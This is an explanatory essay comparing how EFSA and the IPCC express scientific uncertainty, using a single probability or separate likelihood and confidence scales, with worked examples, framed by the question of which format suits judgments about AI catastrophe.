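# One probability or two scales: how EFSA and the IPCC express uncertainty, and which format suits judgments about AI catastrophe

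## The two formats and where they came from

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are public bodies that assess scientific evidence for governments, and both have written rules for how their experts should express uncertainty. EFSA asks its experts to put as much of their uncertainty as they can into one probability, usually a range such as 66–90%, and to describe the rest in words. The IPCC gives its authors two scales, one for stating how likely an outcome is, in words that stand for percentages, and one for rating how much confidence the evidence supports, in words alone. Given the same claim and evidence, an EFSA panel might write "likely (66–90% probability)" and an IPCC chapter team "medium confidence", and a reader would have some trouble telling whether the two groups agreed.

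People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose between the same formats, but they have less evidence and their experts disagree more.

### What the two bodies do

The IPCC, founded in 1988, is the United Nations body that assesses the science of climate change, and 195 governments take its major decisions. According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop on assessment methods, governments and observer organisations nominate the authors, the leaders of three working groups choose among the nominees, and government delegates later negotiate each report's summary line by line. With hundreds of authors spread over many chapters, one team may use "probably" to mean slightly more likely than not and another to mean almost certain, and a delegate comparing the two findings could not tell. In the first two assessment reports,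 each chapter team handled uncertainty in its own way, which led to calls for a common language.

EFSA advises the authorities who regulate food in the European Union, for example on whether people take in enough of a chemical to harm them, but it does not decide what to permit. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) strictly separate these roles, with assessors describing the uncertainty and decision-makers deciding what to do about it. Loose wording such as "negligible risk" mixes the two because it hides a judgment about how much risk people should accept, which is for decision-makers to make. This is one reason EFSA wanted uncertainty expressed in numbers.

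### Probability as a degree of belief

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person or group believes a well-defined claim, given what they know. At 0.75, or 75%, they think the claim is three times as likely to be true as false. The number depends on who gives it and when, so two competent panels can give different probabilities without either having made a mistake. It also differs from a frequency. If 5% of consumers exceed a safe dose, that 5% is a fact about consumers, and a panel can be more or less sure of it.

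Such a number makes sense only for a well-defined question, one that some observation or study could in principle settle without dispute. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, suggest testing a question by naming an experiment or procedure that would determine the answer, even if nobody will ever carry it out. They also advise assessors to check each word of a draft question and replace terms like "high" or "safe". To pass the test, "Is exposure high?" could be rewritten as "Does mean exposure exceed 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day?", with the population and time stated.

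Experts often cannot name a single figure, so EFSA also accepts a range, which it calls an approximate probability. Assessors who write "66–90%" judge that if they took more time to work out a precise probability, it would fall between those two values.

### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's present system. An author team first grades the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It then grades agreement, meaning how far the evidence and the experts point the same way, as low, medium or high. Together the two grades give a position in a nine-cell grid, which determines what the team may then report.

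| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grades | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grades | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grades |
| **Low agreement** | The two grades only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two grades |

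The confidence rating is a verbal judgment of how well a finding is supported, on a five-step scale of very low, low, medium, high and very high. Confidence rises towards the corner of the grid where evidence is robust and agreement is high, but no formula sets the rating, and teams may rate findings in the same cell differently. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against treating the rating as a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other figure. They want authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they include them.

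The idea behind a separate rating is older than the IPCC. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how high a probability is from how much evidence stands behind it, and called the second its weight. A coin that someone has tossed ten thousand times and a coin nobody has ever tossed may both get 50% for heads, with very different weights of evidence. (Regulators also use "weight of evidence" for the procedure of weighing several lines of evidence together, which is another matter.)

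The second scale is a table of likelihood words. "Very likely" means a probability of 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, and so on down to "exceptionally unlikely" at 0–1%. The ranges overlap on purpose, and their edges are "fuzzy". Authors may base a likelihood on statistics, model runs or expert judgment. If they have enough information, they should preferably give a narrower range or a full probability distribution instead of using these words. A team that does not know how likely something is must not write "about as likely as not" and should report its grades for evidence and agreement instead.

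Most IPCC findings carry either a likelihood or a confidence rating, depending on how much the authors can say about the quantity in question. If they barely understand the processes behind it, they report only evidence and agreement. If they know whether it will rise or fall, or its order of magnitude, they assign a confidence rating where they can. If they can give a range, they assign it a likelihood or probability where possible, and otherwise a confidence rating. If they can determine a probability for an event, they report the likelihood, and their confidence should already be high or very high.

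When an IPCC finding gives a likelihood without a confidence level, the implied confidence is high or very high. A team with only medium confidence in a probability has to state both. A reader who does not know this convention will probably take a bare "likely" to be the less careful statement, although under the rules it is the better supported one.

In the note, Mastrandrea and colleagues make two more suggestions that are relevant where experts disagree. The first is that authors rate a cause and its effect separately when one finding depends on another. This is meant for cases where the cause is very uncertain but the effect, if the cause occurs, would be grave and nearly certain. The second is that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts, because, they warn, groups drift towards a shared view and become overconfident in it. The team can then describe the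 spread of estimates or pool them, which means combining them into one figure by a rule such as averaging. Mastrandrea and colleagues give no rule for this, but they advise teams to agree early where they will report a range of views and where a collective one.

### EFSA's single scale

EFSA assessors first list the sources of uncertainty in each part of their work, such as missing studies, measurements of doubtful accuracy, or extrapolation from animals to people. They then judge the combined effect of as many of these as possible on the answer to a well-defined question, and express that effect as a probability. EFSA allows verbal ratings of evidence and agreement at intermediate steps to inform the final judgment, but recommends against using them as the final statement because readers can interpret them in too many ways.

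For the final judgment Benford and colleagues recommend a table of nine ranges, which they adapted from the IPCC's.

| IPCC term (2010) | IPCC range | EFSA term (2018) | EFSA range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (extra term) | 95–100% | Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 66–90% |
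| More likely than not (extra term) | over 50% | More likely than not (additional option) | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (extra term) | 0–5% | Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost impossible | 0–1% |
| No term; report evidence and agreement | none | Inconclusive, cannot conclude, or unknown | 0–100% |

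The two tables use nearly the same words with different meanings. Suppose a group puts a claim at 97%. On the IPCC's table the claim is likely, very likely and extremely likely, and IPCC authors should pick the most informative term. On EFSA's table it is only extremely likely, because EFSA's nine ranges meet only at their end points. The IPCC's "likely" means a probability of at least about 66%, while EFSA's also has an upper limit. The difference is largest for rare events. The IPCC's "unlikely" covers both a 30% chance and a one-in-a-million chance, while EFSA's goes no lower than 10%. Neither table divides the range below 1%, which is a limitation for anyone who cares whether a disaster has a chance of one in two hundred or one in two million. To make that distinction, EFSA's assessors may use their own ranges, and IPCC authors may give figures instead of words.

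EFSA's assessors should also choose the range before the word, and print the percentages in brackets whenever they use the word. Assessors who are very unsure can start from the full 0–100% scale and rule out the ranges that the evidence makes implausible. They may keep several neighbouring ranges. If they can't rule out any, they give no probability and report the question as inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is therefore the widest possible range in the same procedure, whereas an IPCC team in this position does not use the likelihood table at all.

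Assessors can also calculate with approximate probabilities. In an example from Benford and colleagues, assessors judge that there is less than a 10% chance that the concentration of a substance in a food exceeds 10 milligrams per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that people eat more than 0.2 kilograms of the food per day. Daily intake is concentration times consumption, so it can exceed 10 × 0.2 = 2 milligrams only if at least one of them is over its limit. The chance of that is less than 10% + 5% = 15%. This bound holds even if the two uncertainties are linked, because the chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

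Assessors sometimes identify a source of doubt that they cannot include in their probability. EFSA calls this an unquantified uncertainty and requires them to describe it in words next to the figure. The figure then becomes a conditional conclusion, which holds only if their stated assumptions about that doubt are true. The assessors make no claim about how probable those assumptions are. An example is "There is a 90% chance that intake is below the limit, assuming that the unpublished studies resemble the published ones." Benford and colleagues concede in the accompanying opinion that the system does not cover uncertainties nobody has thought of.

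### How the rules changed

The IPCC did not always separate confidence from probability. For its Third Assessment Report in 2001, authors had a confidence scale with numbers attached, and terms for evidence and agreement. The physical scientists of Working Group I also used likelihood terms. The IPCC had not yet introduced overlapping ranges, and their table defined "likely" as a 66–90% chance, the same range EFSA adopted years later.

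The Fourth Assessment Report of 2007 kept the numerical confidence scale. "Very high confidence" then meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10 and "very low" less than 1 in 10. A reader could therefore find two scales expressed as odds, one for whether an outcome would occur and one for whether a statement was right, and these are hard to distinguish for a plain yes-or-no claim. The working groups could also choose among several approaches, so their reports did not all express uncertainty the same way.

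In July 2010, members of all three working groups met at Jasper Ridge in California to agree on one system. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, published a review of the IPCC the same year, and the guidance note published in November adopted key parts of the review's recommendations. The note removed the numbers from the confidence scale and kept the words. Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues (2011) describe the aim for the Fifth Assessment Report as a common framework for the findings of all the working groups.

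EFSA's guidance from 2006 and 2007 covered uncertainty only in estimates of how much of a substance people take in. In its 2015 opinion on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and can linings, EFSA borrowed the IPCC's likelihood table. Its Scientific Committee meanwhile drafted general guidance and ran a one-year trial, in which every EFSA panel and unit had to apply the draft to at least one assessment. Many participants disliked putting numbers on expert judgment. Some argued that uncertainty analysis did not suit their kind of assessment, and others worried about the time it would take. The Committee kept the requirement for all assessments but made the method scalable, so that a panel with days to answer can make a quick group judgment and one with months can run a formal procedure for eliciting probabilities from experts. For fields where the law requires a yes or no, it proposed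 that assessors and decision-makers agree on how much certainty a "yes" requires. EFSA published the final version in January 2018.

EFSA kept the IPCC's likelihood table but removed the overlaps and made the IPCC's optional terms "extremely likely" and "extremely unlikely" a standard step at each end. It left out the separate confidence rating and added a written account of unquantified uncertainties, which has no exact counterpart in the IPCC's system. An EFSA conclusion can therefore also have two parts, a probability and a list of what the probability leaves out. The two bodies disagree mainly about what the second part should be.

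The IPCC's rules have hardly changed since. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, pointed out that the Panel had not updated them in ten years, despite criticism that authors applied them inconsistently. The Panel is now preparing its Seventh Assessment Report, and its February 2026 workshop paper still gave the 2010 note as the reference for confidence statements. The workshop aimed partly to recommend how systematic reviews, which follow a fixed procedure for finding and grading studies, could strengthen the IPCC's practices, including its handling of uncertainty. The paper suggests that GRADE, a method from medicine for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, could complement the existing rules. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a January 2026 preprint by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, also works from the existing guidance.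 One of those colleagues is Michael Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note.

Meanwhile, the IPCC opened Working Group I's first draft to outside experts from 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026). Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported that on 4 December governments agreed on money for 2027 but put off deciding when the reports will appear. The IPCC thus seems to be drafting its Seventh Assessment under the 2010 rules.

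## The case for putting all uncertainty into one probability

EFSA's argument starts with a regulator who asks whether children take in too much of a chemical because the answer will affect what she does. If the uncertainty in the answer made no difference to her, Benford and colleagues point out, she would have no reason to ask and could simply guess. Science rarely leaves only one possible answer, so she needs to know which answers are still possible and whether any of them would mean harm. If some would, she also needs to know how probable they are, so that she can weigh them against the drawbacks of acting.

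Grades for evidence and agreement don't show how likely different outcomes are. Suppose the safe limit for two chemicals is 10 units a day, and two equally careful studies put children's intake at 4–6 units for one and 1–20 for the other. Both findings could get the same grade for evidence, but only the second range includes intakes above the limit. More evidence also doesn't always reduce uncertainty, since a new study or a new expert can raise a problem that nobody had considered. EFSA therefore treats the grades as an aid to assessors in estimating a probability.

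People also read verbal ratings differently. *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*, a 2009 guide by Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues for the US government's climate research programme, describes a test in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "not likely" when the claim was that a chemical causes cancer in people. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 between advisers, and some advisers' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". Readings vary less in other settings. A review of 20 studies, also cited in the guide, put the average meaning of "likely" at 69% and of "unlikely" at 16%, with modest variation between studies. But averages hide differences between individuals, which matter on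 a panel. The IPCC's likelihood words largely avoid this problem because they come with percentages, but its confidence words have had no percentages since 2010.

Finally, the argument goes, someone will turn the words into numbers anyway. If assessors estimate an exposure of 10 and a safe dose of 20, and add only that they have medium confidence, the regulator still has to decide whether the true exposure might be above the safe dose. Her decision implies a view of how far off the two estimates could be, even if she never writes it down. The assessors know where the errors could come from, so Benford and colleagues want them to make that judgment.

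This argument is convincing wherever a decision depends on a comparison, as most food safety decisions do. But it only supports giving a probability, and the IPCC also prefers numbers when its authors know enough. To justify dropping the separate confidence rating, EFSA also has to show that assessors can give a probability even when evidence is poor, and that something else can serve the rating's purpose.

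### Whether thin evidence rules out a probability

Mastrandrea and colleagues provide for a probability in the IPCC's grid only where evidence is robust or agreement is high. EFSA, however, says assessors can in principle give a probability for any well-defined question, whatever the state of the evidence, and cites Morgan and colleagues in support. Morgan and colleagues considered an earlier version of the grid, which had four boxes for more or less evidence and more or less consensus. They judged that experts can use subjective probability in all four, as long as the question is carefully specified and the experts may give a wide range, or several plausible distributions, where they know little. They add that researchers have not settled the matter.

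The case for putting all uncertainty into one probability rests on how subjective probabilities are measured. *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (Cooke, 2014) sets out the standard account, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A person chooses between two tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the other pays the same if the United States wins. If she takes the French ticket, she thinks a French win is more probable. To get a number, the experimenter replaces the American ticket with one that pays the same if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, then changes the number of red balls until she has no preference between the two tickets. If that happens at 30 red balls, her probability for a French win is 30%.

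This procedure requires no minimum of evidence, since someone who knows almost nothing about football can still pick a ticket. It does require that people can eventually tell whether the ticket has won. Benford and colleagues note that one can bet on the score of a match but not on whether it will be a "good game". EFSA doubts that assessors should offer a scientific answer at all if they cannot define their question well enough to settle a bet on it.

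An obvious objection is that someone can choose a ticket without the choice being useful to others. The ignorant fan and the professional scout may both say 30%. A threshold like the IPCC's keeps at least some of the fan's numbers out of a report.

EFSA also has a threshold for giving probabilities, though it is much lower than the IPCC's. Benford and colleagues list 26 objections to quantifying uncertainty that people raised during the drafting of EFSA's guidance, and reply to each. To the objection that evidence is lacking, they reply that with no evidence at all, assessors can give neither a probability nor a scientific conclusion. They also accept that an assessor may be unable to quantify some source of uncertainty, even for a well-defined question. So both bodies accept that assessors sometimes can't give a probability. The IPCC's authors use a grid to decide when this is the case,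 while EFSA's assessors find out by trying. Morgan and colleagues also think that uncertainty can become so great that ordinary probabilistic analysis stops making sense, and that a rough bound might then work better, but they admit that this point is hard to identify.

Opponents of quantifying often cite the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty". Cooke, like Benford and colleagues, replies that Knight was willing to call the two "objective" and "subjective" probability. Cooke adds that Knight wrote before the philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out, in 1926, how to measure a degree of belief. That is a fair point about Knight, but it doesn't settle how good such a measurement is when the person knows very little.

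### What replaces the confidence rating

In place of the rating, EFSA mainly uses the width of the range. Assessors can give a wider range when their evidence is weaker or their expertise is further from the question. Two panels might both think a claim is probably true, but one might write 70–80% and the other 40–95%.

But Benford and colleagues also allow ranges for convenience. If a regulator only needs to know that the chance of harm is below 5%, assessors can write "less than 5%" even if they know more. Unless the panel explains, a reader can't tell whether a wide range means the panel knew little or stopped early. Whether width could replace the rating even if assessors used it only for weak evidence is a separate, partly mathematical question.

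The other substitute is the written list of sources of doubt that the assessors could not quantify. EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, a tutorial for its assessors, specifies what to write about each one:

- where in the assessment it comes up, and why
- in what way it affects the result, though not by what amount
- what stops them from putting a number on it
- which assumptions they have made about it
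- what further work might reduce it or pin it down

When assessors list a doubt they have left out of their probability range, they may not use any word that implies how large or how likely the problem is, such as "unlikely" or "negligible". Benford and colleagues argue that an assessor who feels able to write "unlikely" has already made a judgment of probability, so she should put a number on it and include it in the range. Only doubts whose size the assessors can say nothing about should stay on the list.

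An earlier example shows why EFSA prefers a rough number to an entry on the list. Intake has a 90% chance of being below the limit if the unpublished studies resemble the published ones. If the assessors have no view on how probable that assumption is, the overall chance that intake is below the limit could be anything from 0 to 100%. If they judge the assumption at least 80% probable, the range narrows to 72–92%. The low end is the worst case, in which intake is always over the limit when the assumption fails (0.8 × 0.9 = 72%). The high end is the best case, in which intake is always under the limit when the assumption fails (72% + 20% = 92%).

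A conditional conclusion gives readers little information without a judgment of how probable its condition is, so Benford and colleagues tell assessors to consider whether to offer it as advice or report that the assessment is inconclusive. EFSA offered a conditional conclusion in 2008, after melamine, an industrial chemical, turned up in Chinese milk powder. It reported that children in a high-exposure scenario would exceed the tolerable daily intake, and that nobody knew whether such a scenario might occur in Europe. Regulators could ignore this conclusion, pay for more research or take precautions, and each choice implied a guess about how probable the scenario was. EFSA says assessors are better placed to make this kind of guess. Benford and colleagues acknowledge this, and use it as a further reason to quantify as much as possible.

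The ban on words for the size of unquantified doubts also means that a regulator with a list of eight learns the cause of each but not which ones worry the assessors most. An IPCC team may at least call the evidence for one finding "limited" and for another "medium".

### Six assessors and one estimate

While drafting its guidance, EFSA tried several methods on the melamine case, including a version of the IPCC's grid. The worst-case estimate was that European children who ate a lot of chocolate made with contaminated milk powder would take in 269% of the tolerable daily intake. Six assessors graded the evidence for this figure and the agreement about it, then chose a level of confidence. EFSA had expanded the scales for evidence and agreement from three steps to four. The assessors saw and discussed each other's judgments and could revise their own.

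All six assessors graded the evidence low to medium and the agreement high, but four rated their confidence medium to high and two rated it low to medium. EFSA's version of the grid, like the original, did not specify which confidence rating follows from those grades, so each assessor had to base the rating partly on something else. A reader of the final report would have no way to know what that was.

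The result is even odder given the exercise immediately before it, in which seven assessors rated the uncertainty about the same worst-case exposure and, after discussion, all settled on "medium to high". The group then rated its confidence, by four to two, as medium to high as well, although confidence should fall as uncertainty rises. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the steps on the two scales have no common meaning, but a regulator who received both would have good reason to be puzzled.

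This one case shows that people can agree on both grades and still disagree on the rating, but not how often this happens or how far apart people usually end up. Six people rated one figure, and their ratings were only one step apart. They could judge agreement from the spread of their own earlier scores, whereas the IPCC means agreement across a scientific community. Benford and colleagues warn that they did the melamine examples only to illustrate the methods, and that nobody should take them as good practice.

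The six also did not give probabilities for the same claim, so they might have disagreed just as much in numbers. But readers could then have seen how large the disagreement was. If two assessors say 50% and four say 75%, everyone can see the gap and ask about it, while nobody knows how far "low to medium" is from "medium to high". Benford and colleagues ask how far above the tolerable daily intake the true worst-case exposure might be, given these confidence ratings, but the ratings don't provide that information.

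### Combining findings

Conclusions often depend on several findings all being true, and arguments about AI catastrophe usually do. Cooke objects that confidence ratings give no reliable way to work out how confident to be that all the findings are true. His example is a 2010 report by the US National Research Council that based its first main conclusion about climate change on six statements. Each had "high" or "very high" confidence on the IPCC's scale at the time, where "high" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

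If each of the six statements has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true could be anything from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if they are always either all true or all false, and about 26% (0.8⁶) if they are independent. It can be 0 because the six 20% chances of being false add up to 120%, which is enough for at least one statement to be false in every case.

Cooke also gives a simpler case, in which someone picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random. One can have high confidence that the number is less than 9 and high confidence that it is greater than 2, since each is true of eight of the ten numbers. But only the six numbers from 3 to 8 satisfy both, so the chance that both are true is 60%.

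If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.8, the chance that both are true is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The claims need not be independent if the second rating is conditional on the first claim. For example, two of the council's statements were that the Earth is warming and that human activity accounts for most of the warming. If the second rating means "given that the Earth is warming, there is an 80% chance that humans are mainly responsible", the chance that both are true is again 0.64. On the old scale this is about midway between "high" and "medium" (5 in 10), and Cooke counts it as medium. A third such claim would lower the joint probability to 0.51. Cooke adds that the council's wording does not make clear whether the second rating was conditional.

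This calculation no longer applies directly to the IPCC's findings, because the IPCC removed the numbers four years before Cooke's paper and nobody can multiply "high" by "high". But IPCC authors still have to decide what to say about a conclusion that depends on two high-confidence findings, and they now have no arithmetic to go by, right or wrong. Benford and colleagues observe that people can make up rules for combining verbal ratings, but that no such rule has a valid theoretical basis.

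One way to rate a conclusion is to give it the lowest rating among its parts. This is reasonable if the rating describes only the quality of support, but a conclusion with ten high-confidence parts would still get "high confidence", even though the chance that all ten hold may be small. Assessors could instead rate the combined claim directly, but they would then be combining uncertainties without a calculation, which Benford and colleagues, citing psychological research, say people often do badly.

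Probabilities show how serious the difficulty is, though they don't remove it. EFSA's method adds up each claim's chance of being false, which gives a minimum probability that all the claims are true, however the claims are related. If two claims each have a probability of 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 60%. For six such claims the minimum is zero, so assessors can say nothing useful until they work out how the claims depend on one another. To be at least 80% sure of all six by this method, they would need to be about 97% sure of each.

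### False precision

A common complaint about EFSA's approach is that a number such as 72% suggests knowledge nobody has. Several of the 26 objections are versions of this complaint. Benford and colleagues reply that experts who think their judgment is too precise should adjust it until it no longer seems too precise, and that doubt about a probability should be included in the probability itself, as a wider range.

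This answers the complaint about single figures, but it works less well for ranges, because each end of a range is itself a precise number. Cooke, who agrees with EFSA that experts should quantify, makes this criticism. He imagines an expert who puts the chance that ice sheets add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 at between 10% and 50%, and asks in effect why the expert shouldn't average over that interval and report one figure. Benford and colleagues acknowledge that traditional Bayesians, who treat all probability as degree of belief, accept only precise probabilities. So people who want experts to give numbers disagree about whether to accept ranges. The exact ends of a range seldom matter much in practice, since few decisions would change if the 10% became 8%.

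A more serious problem is that people make their ranges too narrow. Morgan and colleagues summarise experiments in which people gave ranges for quantities researchers could check, such as the distance between two places. The middle half of each person's distribution should have contained the true value about 50% of the time, but it typically did so 20–40% of the time. Values people had given a 2% chance turned up in 5% to 50% of cases. Experts do this too. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, physicists' margin of error for the recommended speed of light did not include today's value.

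Advice to widen a range helps only people who know how much to widen it. EFSA uses training and formal methods of questioning experts to counter such biases. These experiments tested ranges for quantities, not probabilities, but there is no obvious reason why people would be better at giving ranges for probabilities, which is a less familiar task.

Verbal ratings don't cure overconfidence, however. An overconfident panel will write "high confidence" as readily as 90–95%. The researchers could detect the overconfidence in these experiments only because people had given numbers. That advantage shrinks for rare events and events that can happen only once, because there are too few outcomes to check the numbers against.

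### Unknown unknowns

The hardest objection for EFSA to answer is that a probability can leave out problems nobody has thought of. Morgan and colleagues quote the journalist Dianne Dumanoski on the ozone layer. Scientists argued early on about whether it would lose 7% or 13% within a hundred years. In 1985, a British Antarctic Survey report showed losses of around 50% over Antarctica. A probability range drawn from the earlier debate would not have included a loss that large.

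Benford and colleagues reply that a probability implies no judgment about unknown unknowns, and that all scientific advice is conditional on assumptions about them. This is true, and it applies to the IPCC's confidence ratings too. Those ratings also depend on existing evidence, and a field whose experts all share a blind spot can score high on agreement.

But a regulator who reads "5%" will probably take it as the chance that the thing happens, not the chance that it happens if nobody has overlooked anything important. EFSA expects her to allow for the difference herself, and suggests she might treat novel issues differently from those with a long history of research. To do that, she has to judge how likely a surprise is in a young field. Everywhere else, EFSA says assessors should make such judgments because they know the science, and it gives no good reason for an exception here.

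EFSA's own rules partly solve this problem. One of the 26 objections is that nobody can give probabilities without a complete list of the possibilities. Benford and colleagues answer that assessors need to define only the answer they are judging, not all the alternatives. In 1984 a panel could have given a probability that ozone loss over some region would exceed 13% by 2000 from any cause, including causes it didn't know about. It could have considered how often similar forecasts had been badly wrong, and allowed for that.

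So Benford and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that a probability cannot include unknown unknowns. Assessors can't itemise surprises, but they can allow for them. Allowing enough is harder, and Benford and colleagues themselves warn that people tend to underestimate the probability of alternatives that nobody has spelled out. A reader who sees only the final range can't tell whether the panel made any such allowance. She couldn't tell from the IPCC's "limited evidence" either, but she would learn that the number came from a field with little evidence.

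## The case for rating confidence separately

Telling a regulator that a figure comes from a field with little evidence gives her information that the figure itself does not contain. Keynes gave the classic account of this in a chapter of his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*, reprinted in his collected writings as *The Weight of Arguments* (1978). For Keynes, a probability depends on the balance between the evidence for and against a claim, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight.

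High weight doesn't make a probability more likely to be correct. Keynes held that if someone says 50% on little evidence and later 70% on more, both figures were right for the evidence they had at the time. Weight also differs from how widely the possible values are spread. Suppose a quantity is probably 5, 6 or 7 but might be 8 or 9, and a new study rules out 6 and 7. Researchers now know more, but the remaining values, 5, 8 and 9, are more spread out.

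Keynes was not sure that weight mattered in practice, and found it hard to think of a clear case in which it should change a decision. But he returned to the idea in his *General Theory* when discussing investors' expectations. Runde's *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to a footnote there in which Keynes explains that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable" and refers readers back to the earlier chapter.

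### Two coins at 50%

Two coins can illustrate the distinction with numbers. Suppose one has landed heads in 99 of 198 tosses and the other has never been tossed. Statisticians often describe what they know about a coin's long-run frequency of heads with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). The probability of heads on the next toss is a/(a + b), each head adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b. Beta(1, 1) treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally probable, so it suits the untossed coin. Adding 99 heads and 99 tails gives Beta(100, 100) for the other coin.

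| | Tested coin, Beta(100, 100) | Untested coin, Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| Range with a 95% chance of containing the true frequency | about 43–57% | 2.5–97.5% |
| Probability of heads after one more toss lands heads | 50.2% (101/201) | 66.7% (2/3) |
| Probability of heads after ten heads in a row | 52.4% (110/210) | 91.7% (11/12) |

If assessors report only "50%" for each coin, a reader can't tell that one more toss would barely move one estimate but would move the other by 17 points. With a second scale, the assessors could add "high confidence" to the first estimate and "low confidence" to the second.

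Something similar happened with climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 1990 the IPCC gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. In 2007 it raised the lower end to 2 °C, but in 2013 it returned to the 1990 range and called it "likely". By then there was far more research to draw on, including observed warming, reconstructions of past climates and several generations of computer models. Readers could not see this progress by comparing the 1990 and 2013 ranges. The IPCC attached high confidence to the 2013 range, but it had no confidence scale in 1990, so readers could not see the improvement in the ratings either. By 2021 the likely range had narrowed to 2.5–4 °C.

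### Saying only as much as the evidence allows

The IPCC sets out six cases, labelled A to F, for how authors should report a quantity, depending on what they know about it. Mastrandrea and colleagues credit the idea to Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005), in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*. In the 2005 scheme, assessors start with the most precise kind of statement. To give a full probability distribution, they have to justify its shape and its 5th and 95th percentiles, and look for any process that might push those percentiles further out. If they can't defend a statement, they try the next most precise kind.

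| What assessors can defend (2005 scheme) | Nearest IPCC case (2010) | What IPCC authors report |
|---|---|---|
| A full probability distribution | F | The distribution or its percentiles |
| Lower and upper bounds | D | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| An order of magnitude | C | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| The direction of a change | B | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
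| Good arguments for a change in either direction | A | Evidence and agreement, with what would lead to each direction |
| Almost nothing ("effective ignorance") | A | Evidence and agreement |

The remaining IPCC case, E, applies when authors can give a probability for an event. The 2005 scheme has no separate step for it.

Kandlikar and colleagues developed the scheme partly in response to a diagram in the IPCC's 2001 report, which showed how strongly greenhouse gases, dust and other agents warm or cool the planet. The IPCC drew an uncertainty bar for each agent, but said that the bars had no statistical basis, and rated scientific understanding of about three quarters of the agents as "very low". A policy analyst could do little with such a bar. Under the 2005 scheme, greenhouse gases would get a full distribution. For sulphate particles, assessors might give only an order of magnitude,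 or say only that the particles cool the planet. For mineral dust, whose bar ran from cooling to warming, assessors would probably give the arguments for both.

This is a good case against always asking for a probability. "Sulphates cool the planet" is a modest claim that experts can defend, and it is more useful to a reader than a range whose ends nobody endorses. But the scheme is weakest where it stops using numbers. Assessors may state an expected direction if the arguments for it are "significantly more compelling" than those against. Kandlikar and colleagues give that phrase no probability because assessors at this step lack the precision to use one. Readers therefore can't tell whether "expected" means 60% or 95%. An EFSA panel could say it is "at least 90% probable that sulphates cool the planet" without claiming to know by how much.

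Kandlikar and colleagues also object to using the two scales together. If a forecaster says there is a 99% chance of rain tomorrow but that she has very low confidence in this, people will reasonably ask how she can be nearly certain about something she doesn't understand. Kandlikar and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to give any likelihood a low confidence rating.

The coin example suggests that they are right about extreme probabilities but not middling ones. Someone who starts from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), needs at least 98 heads, even with no tails, before she can put the chance of heads at 99%. She could get there faster if she began with a strong opinion that the coin favors heads, but then she would be relying on whatever evidence gave her that opinion. A probability of 50% needs no tosses, so "50%, low confidence" is a sensible description of the untested coin.

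The IPCC has partly addressed this objection. According to its *Annex A* (2017), which compares its older and newer guidance, the InterAcademy Council's review recommended probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, which led to the IPCC's rule that confidence behind a likelihood should be high or very high. The review also warned against using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes, so the IPCC removed the scale's numbers. In practice, IPCC reports sometimes give a likelihood with less confidence. For example, the 2013 report called a climate sensitivity above 6 °C "very unlikely" with medium confidence.

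### Why "about as likely as not" can't mean "we don't know"

A team needs a reason to write "about as likely as not", because the phrase rules out probabilities below a third and above two thirds. The 198 tosses of the tested coin provide one. A team that knows nothing about a process has no such reason, and if it used the phrase, readers would mistake its ignorance for balanced evidence.

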